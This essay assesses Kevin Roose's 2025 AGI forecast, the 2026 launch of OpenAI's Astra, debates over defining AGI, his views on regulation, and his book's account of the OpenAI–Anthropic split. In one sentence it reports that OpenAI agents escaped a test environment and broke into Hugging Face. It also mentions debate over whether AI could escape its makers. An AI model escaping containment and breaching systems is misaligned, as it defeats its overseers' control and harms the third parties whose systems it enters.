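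Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" (reproduced in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He congratulated OpenAI, and said it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were coming online next. According to TechSpot (2026), this was his second such declaration of the year. In March he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, and on an earnings call he had dismissed the milestone as senseless.

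Huang's post shouldn't count towards Roose's forecast, because Nvidia didn't build Astra and was hardly a neutral judge of it. Brockman's remarks should count, because he is OpenAI's president and said at the company's own launch event that he thought it had reached AGI. He qualified the claim enough that it wasn't an official declaration, so a strict scorer would leave the forecast open, with a year of Roose's window left. On any ordinary reading, though, Roose was right, and the claim came about eighteen months after he predicted it. He deserves some credit, since industry leaders were disowning the term only a year earlier.

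Brockman's claim that the AGI era had arrived didn't come with the most relevant evidence. OpenAI's own definition, quoted by Fox Business, requires an AGI to work with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at most economically valuable jobs. OpenAI has its own benchmark for such work, GDPval, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that the company left GDPval out of its launch materials. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly on the benchmark.

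### Does the word matter?

Roose had predicted the argument that followed. He wrote in March 2025 that people would debate whether an announced AGI was real, but that the debate mostly wouldn't matter because humans would be "losing our monopoly on human-level intelligence" either way.

Read thinks the word matters a lot. He complains that AGI has no agreed definition that anyone could measure, so nobody can establish that it has arrived. In his newsletter he listed some of the meanings people give it, including the birth of a superintelligence, a computer that does email jobs, and AI companies no longer losing money. The last was partly serious. According to documents he cites, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. He told CJR that journalists who say AGI is coming "become part of the industry".

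He was right about the definition, and the experts are still divided. Two weeks after the launch, Musser reported in the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others AI still lacks essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came with the first large language models, because a system that learns language well enough can be asked to do an open-ended range of things, and AGI was meant to be general. Joscha Bach, who helped pioneer the field, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, has been using Astra and says it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and lacks a creative spark.

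None of them disputes that these systems are powerful, which was Roose's broader point. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, makes a similar argument about schools. He calls Astra "proto-AGI" and doesn't think it has shown human-level intelligence across the full range of real life, but he thinks a system could make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete without meeting anyone's definition of AGI. The loudest worries that September were about OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and those worries didn't depend on a definition of AGI either.

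But the definition matters to anyone who has to decide what to prepare for. A school that expects computers to take over office work needs a new curriculum. A government that expects a superintelligence has different problems, and neither can tell from "AGI is coming" which future to plan for. Read advised dropping the word and keeping the claim, because a person can say that AI is powerful without saying that AGI is near. Roose could have taken that advice without changing much. His headline uses the phrase "Powerful A.I.", and only one of his four claims needs the term AGI, the one about what companies would announce.

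### Preparing for 2036

Roose's last claim is the easiest to defend, because it could hold even if he is wrong about 2026. Somebody who thinks he is ten years too early can still agree that schools, companies and governments should start preparing now. But the claim does assume that AGI, or something with similar effects, is reasonably likely to arrive at some point, and that the preparations take little enough money and effort that people won't much regret them if it doesn't.

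Read's deepest objection to the term AGI is about this urgency. He thinks the term treats a long, continuing process as a single moment, so people wait anxiously for an "eschatological product announcement" instead of dealing with the AI they already have. The AI Now Institute similarly argues that AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harms of current systems. This complaint is reasonable against a column in which Roose says AGI is probably a year or two away. It applies less to the 2036 argument, in which he drops the deadline and still wants people to act.

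The institute's argument about cost is stronger. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, an AI program driven partly by fear of Japan, and it failed to meet its own goals. More recently, Schmidt has dismissed the harm data centers do to the climate, arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. If AGI doesn't come, that will look like a terrible bet. But both examples involve spending to build advanced AI, while Roose was asking people to prepare for its effects. Much of that preparation, such as teaching students how AI works, would be worth doing even without AGI.

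There is no well-documented later revision of his timeline. The closest to an update is the description of *The AGI Chronicles* on Simon & Schuster's *Books by Kevin Roose*, which calls it "the inside story of the birth of AGI". The book's subtitle is already about the race to create an artificial superintelligence. But the description is marketing and doesn't establish whether Roose himself thinks AGI already exists.

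## What he says about regulation and competition between laboratories

Roose wants governments to prepare for AGI, but he has rarely backed a particular law. His columns are clearer about the faults in existing efforts, mainly that politicians move too slowly and companies disclose too little. He has written much more about the rivalry between AI companies, the main subject of The AGI Chronicles.

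### What he wants from governments

In his March 2025 column on powerful AI, Roose listed some sensible preparations, including regulations against the most serious AI harms, stronger cybersecurity, better energy infrastructure and AI lessons in schools. The list endorses regulation in principle but doesn't specify which harms a law should cover or what should happen to a company that breaks it.

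A month earlier, he attended the AI summit in Paris and complained in a Times column, "5 Notes From the Big A.I. Summit in Paris," that officials hadn't grasped how soon powerful systems might arrive. He compared them to people on horseback trying to fit seat belts to a passing Lamborghini. He also described the mood of the meeting, reporting that European leaders were having second thoughts about strict rules and that the people most worried about catastrophe were losing influence. His own complaint was about speed, and its strength depends on his timelines. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate is nearly useless if AGI is two years away, but the officials' pace looks more sensible if AGI is twenty years away.

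Roose has been firmest about disclosure. In October 2023 he wrote about a Stanford index that scored AI companies on how much they revealed about their models, and most scored poorly. Executives told him that openness would invite lawsuits, help competitors or make misuse easier. He wasn't persuaded, and argued that the public needed to see inside systems that might transform people's lives.

Roose was lukewarm about voluntary promises. In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed with the White House to test their models before release and share information about risks. Roose went through the commitments one by one in "How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?" He thought the deal was a reasonable first step but largely symbolic, because nobody could enforce it and the companies already did much of what it asked. President Biden's executive order that October went further and required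 developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Roose described it as a middle path. He worried about regulating too late, but also about rules going out of date, as he thought the European Union's 2021 draft of its AI Act had when generative AI arrived.

Hard Fork returned to voluntary testing in August 2026, in an episode on the White House's voluntary review of frontier models. Roose's 2023 complaint about enforcement applies to any voluntary scheme, but it is unclear whether he wants this one to be compulsory. By then, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), technology executives were lobbying Washington hard with many rival plans for superintelligence, which differed over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it.

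His views on two big fights over state law are also unclear, although Hard Fork covered both. The first was over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The second was over federal pre-emption, in which Congress would stop states from regulating AI. Someone with Roose's timelines has an obvious reason to oppose pre-emption if Congress has nothing ready to replace the state laws, but that is an inference from his other views and shouldn't be attributed to him.

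In 2022, Roose encouraged AI workers to talk to journalists, and in 2024 he reported on the OpenAI employees who spoke out, but neither amounts to backing a specific legal protection for whistleblowers.

Roose's view on pausing AI development is the hardest to determine. In May 2023, he wrote the Times news story about a one-sentence statement, signed by many of the industry's leaders, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but he was reporting their view. His request in 2024 for less restricted chatbots doesn't settle the question either, since a person can want livelier chatbots while opposing the training of much more powerful ones. The idea of a pause has since moved from the fringe into the AI companies. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, relays an Axios investigation based on more than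 two dozen interviews, in which some researchers wanted to halt all training of new models. It is unclear whether Roose agrees with them.

### "Team Capitalism" and the OpenAI board

Roose's account of the race begins with the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit, and its board had a legal duty to the mission of building AGI for everyone's benefit, even at investors' expense. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned with a mostly new board.

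In a Times column headlined "A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now," Roose interpreted the crisis as a fight between two sides with different ideas of AI, which he called Team Capitalism and Team Leviathan. Team Capitalism saw AI as a powerful and profitable tool, like the steam engine, while Team Leviathan saw it as something closer to an alien creature that needed extreme caution. He declared that Team Capitalism had won.

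This was a persuasive account of the result, because a board that can fire the chief executive but can't keep the staff or the computers has little real power, whatever authority its charter gives it. But it oversimplified the cause. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarizes a later article in The Atlantic by Karen Hao, who interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the summary, Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, told three board members that he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI". The board had also found that Altman had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the company's safety protocols. The directors had doubts about Altman's honesty as well as about commercial AI, and these are hard to separate when he is in charge of the safety process.

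### The split between Altman and Amodei

*The AGI Chronicles* (Roose, 2026) draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and on unpublished company documents and research memos. It covers Altman's firing, Google's attempt to catch up, and White House officials struggling to understand a technology that was changing faster than they could regulate it.

On 29 September 2026, The Atlantic published an excerpt about why Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. 龙 describes the excerpt in detail in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and became its vice president of research. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal essay arguing that machine intelligence was mainly a matter of scale, which helped turn the company towards large language models. By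 2020 he regarded Altman as a two-faced manipulator and Greg Brockman as reckless and power-hungry.

Elon Musk was withdrawing from OpenAI in 2017, and the company needed another source of funds. Five people with knowledge of the matter told Roose that Brockman and Sutskever came up with a "Countries Plan", an auction in which the United States and other major powers would bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. The two men reasoned that governments would eventually seize the technology anyway, so OpenAI might as well sell it while it needed the cash. Amodei was appalled, and in an email that December he warned the other leaders that the plan would worsen an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

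OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. In another summary of the excerpt, 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), the plan starts as an alliance of countries that would develop AGI together and share the benefits, and only later becomes a contest for priority access. The two sides may be describing different stages of the plan, OpenAI the first and Amodei's allies the second.

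Microsoft's investment ended the plan but caused another quarrel. In its charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with any safer project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. Amodei wanted the deal to protect that promise by preventing Microsoft from blocking a future merger. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. According to Roose, Amodei believed that Altman had either given in to get the deal done or never raised the matter, and had then lied to him about it. Amodei began keeping a record of the times he thought Altman had misled him. In one case, Altman gave him a list of customers approved to test GPT-3, and Amodei said he later found a longer one.

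In 2020 Amodei gave Altman his conditions for staying, including a veto for the safety team over new products. He expected Altman to refuse but hoped the demand would force concessions. The seven future founders had a private Slack channel where they planned what to do if the talks failed. Both sides came to call the separation "the divorce". Under its terms, the departing group could recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks, after which neither company would poach from the other for a year. The group could also take some research documents, and each side promised not to disparage the other in public.

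The excerpt includes criticism of Amodei as well as his case against Altman. Former colleagues complained that he would declare something morally right, or necessary for safety, as a shortcut to winning an argument, which infuriated people on other teams. Some OpenAI employees still describe him and his sister Daniela as power-hungry hypocrites who warn about AI while speeding up the race to build it.

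### Personalities, beliefs or money?

Much of the book's publicity emphasized personalities. The publisher's page for The AGI Chronicles quotes David Pierce of The Verge on "how a few executives, and the relationships between them" came to determine the future. Here & Now's radio interview *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) describes the feuds in its title as "driving the AI race".

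The feuds do explain why there are two companies instead of one, and possibly some of the hurry. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reported that each company also wanted to list its shares first, partly to establish its chief executive as the leading voice of AI. Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later.

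The lab leaders' beliefs explain why they entered the race. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, a summary based on the book and Roose's interviews, traces Amodei's thinking to the atomic bomb. Amodei's hero is Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, helped start the Manhattan Project and then tried to restrain the bomb's use. Amodei has likened himself to Szilard, who decided that once others knew how to build the bomb, America had to build it before Nazi Germany did. Altman's central belief is that scaling has no limit. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, doubted that scaling would work. He had imagined scientists and world leaders developing AGI slowly, but is now in a race he never wanted. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) reports that executives have argued for a decade or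 more about whether AI could escape its makers.

But the best evidence in the book points to incentives, because Anthropic's founding was close to an experiment. Its founders had left Altman, whom they distrusted, chosen their own colleagues and agreed about safety, yet they ended up in much the same race as he did, despite their different intentions. In 2021, according to 龙, Amodei imagined a research laboratory of about 50 people and thought AGI would cost roughly $10 billion to build. By the winter of 2025, Anthropic had thousands of employees. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes it a year later as a $1 trillion public company that was losing allies in the safety movement.

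Amodei's theory helps explain why. If intelligence comes mostly from scale, then a laboratory needs enormous computing power to stay at the frontier, and it has to get the money from investors or customers however virtuous its leaders are. The experiment isn't clean, because OpenAI was already racing when Anthropic began, and Anthropic's leaders might say they had to keep up. But that explanation is also based on competition, and it fits Roose's 2023 column better than the talk of feuds does. If competition is the main cause, replacing Altman with someone more trustworthy would help less than rules that bind every laboratory. Roose's reporting supports such rules more strongly than he has himself.

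### What insiders leave out

The British publisher presents *The AGI Chronicles* as the story of AGI in the words of those building it and those who want to prevent it. These people know things nobody else does, but they also share assumptions. Nearly everyone inside a frontier laboratory thinks AGI is possible and the work is historic, so 150 interviews with them are not 150 independent opinions on either point. People who label data, live near data centers or lose work to AI don't know what Altman told Amodei in 2019, but they might give a different account of what mattered.

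Memory is another problem, because people were describing quarrels from six or nine years earlier, after one side had become very rich. Documents help, such as Amodei's email of December 2017, which shows what he objected to at the time, before Anthropic existed. The argument over Microsoft is much harder to settle, since Amodei's belief that Altman lied to him isn't evidence of what Altman said to Microsoft. Because Amodei kept a record of his grievances, his side may simply have left better material for a journalist to find.

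Both companies also have a financial interest in how the story is told. Anthropic's internal brand strategy casts it as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, that To Vima republished. A founding story about principled people leaving a reckless company helps advertise that brand. According to The Decoder's summary, Hagey's reporting also supports the safety explanation of the split, but she found personal slights, power struggles and resentment at being overlooked too, especially between Brockman and Amodei. She also heard about the idea of selling AGI to governments. Her agreement with Roose makes the basic story more credible, although the two reporters may have talked to some of the same people.

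Reviews have been favorable, and Roose lists starred ones from Publishers Weekly and Kirkus. The Kirkus review calls the book a record of "the strangest decade in our history" and leaves open whether the change was for better or worse. Advance praise is less useful for judging the book, because publishers collect it to sell copies. Walter Isaacson, for instance, admires the "bitter rivalries" and "very colorful characters", which are better reasons to enjoy the book than to believe its explanation of the race between laboratories.

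### Owning the show

Roose now has a financial stake of his own. When he announced that he was leaving the Times, he wrote that he and Newton wanted to "build something we would own", a company that would take AI progress seriously and be clear-eyed about the risks. His website bills Machine Gods as "the official podcast of the Singularity". The slogan is a joke, but it would be awkward for the show if AI turned out to be ordinary. He has more incentive to present AI as important than to be optimistic about it, since frightened listeners tune in as well as excited ones.

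Ownership can make his views more expensive to give up, but it can't explain how he came to them. He was a salaried columnist when he wrote that AGI was near, and his employer, the Times, was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The Times's editors no longer check the show, though The Atlantic edits what he writes for it.

His business partner has a more direct conflict of interest. Newton (2026) discloses at the top of *The AI safety vibe shift* that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Disclosure lets the audience take the connection into account, but the conflict remains, and it will come up constantly on a show that covers the feud between OpenAI and Anthropic every week.

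Access to the laboratories' leaders matters at least as much as ownership, because Hard Fork interviewed Altman and Amodei twice each and Hassabis three times, and a new show about AI needs guests like them. Roose says he tries to follow advice from Floyd Norris, a former Times columnist, who told him that reporters earn respect "not by being a cheerleader but by being accurate" and "fair even to those you criticize". The Atlantic excerpt mostly meets that standard. It includes OpenAI's denial and the complaints about Amodei's moralizing. It also reports that Amodei called Altman and OpenAI "evil" on Anthropic's internal Slack, and that a communications executive asked him to delete the message in case it leaked.
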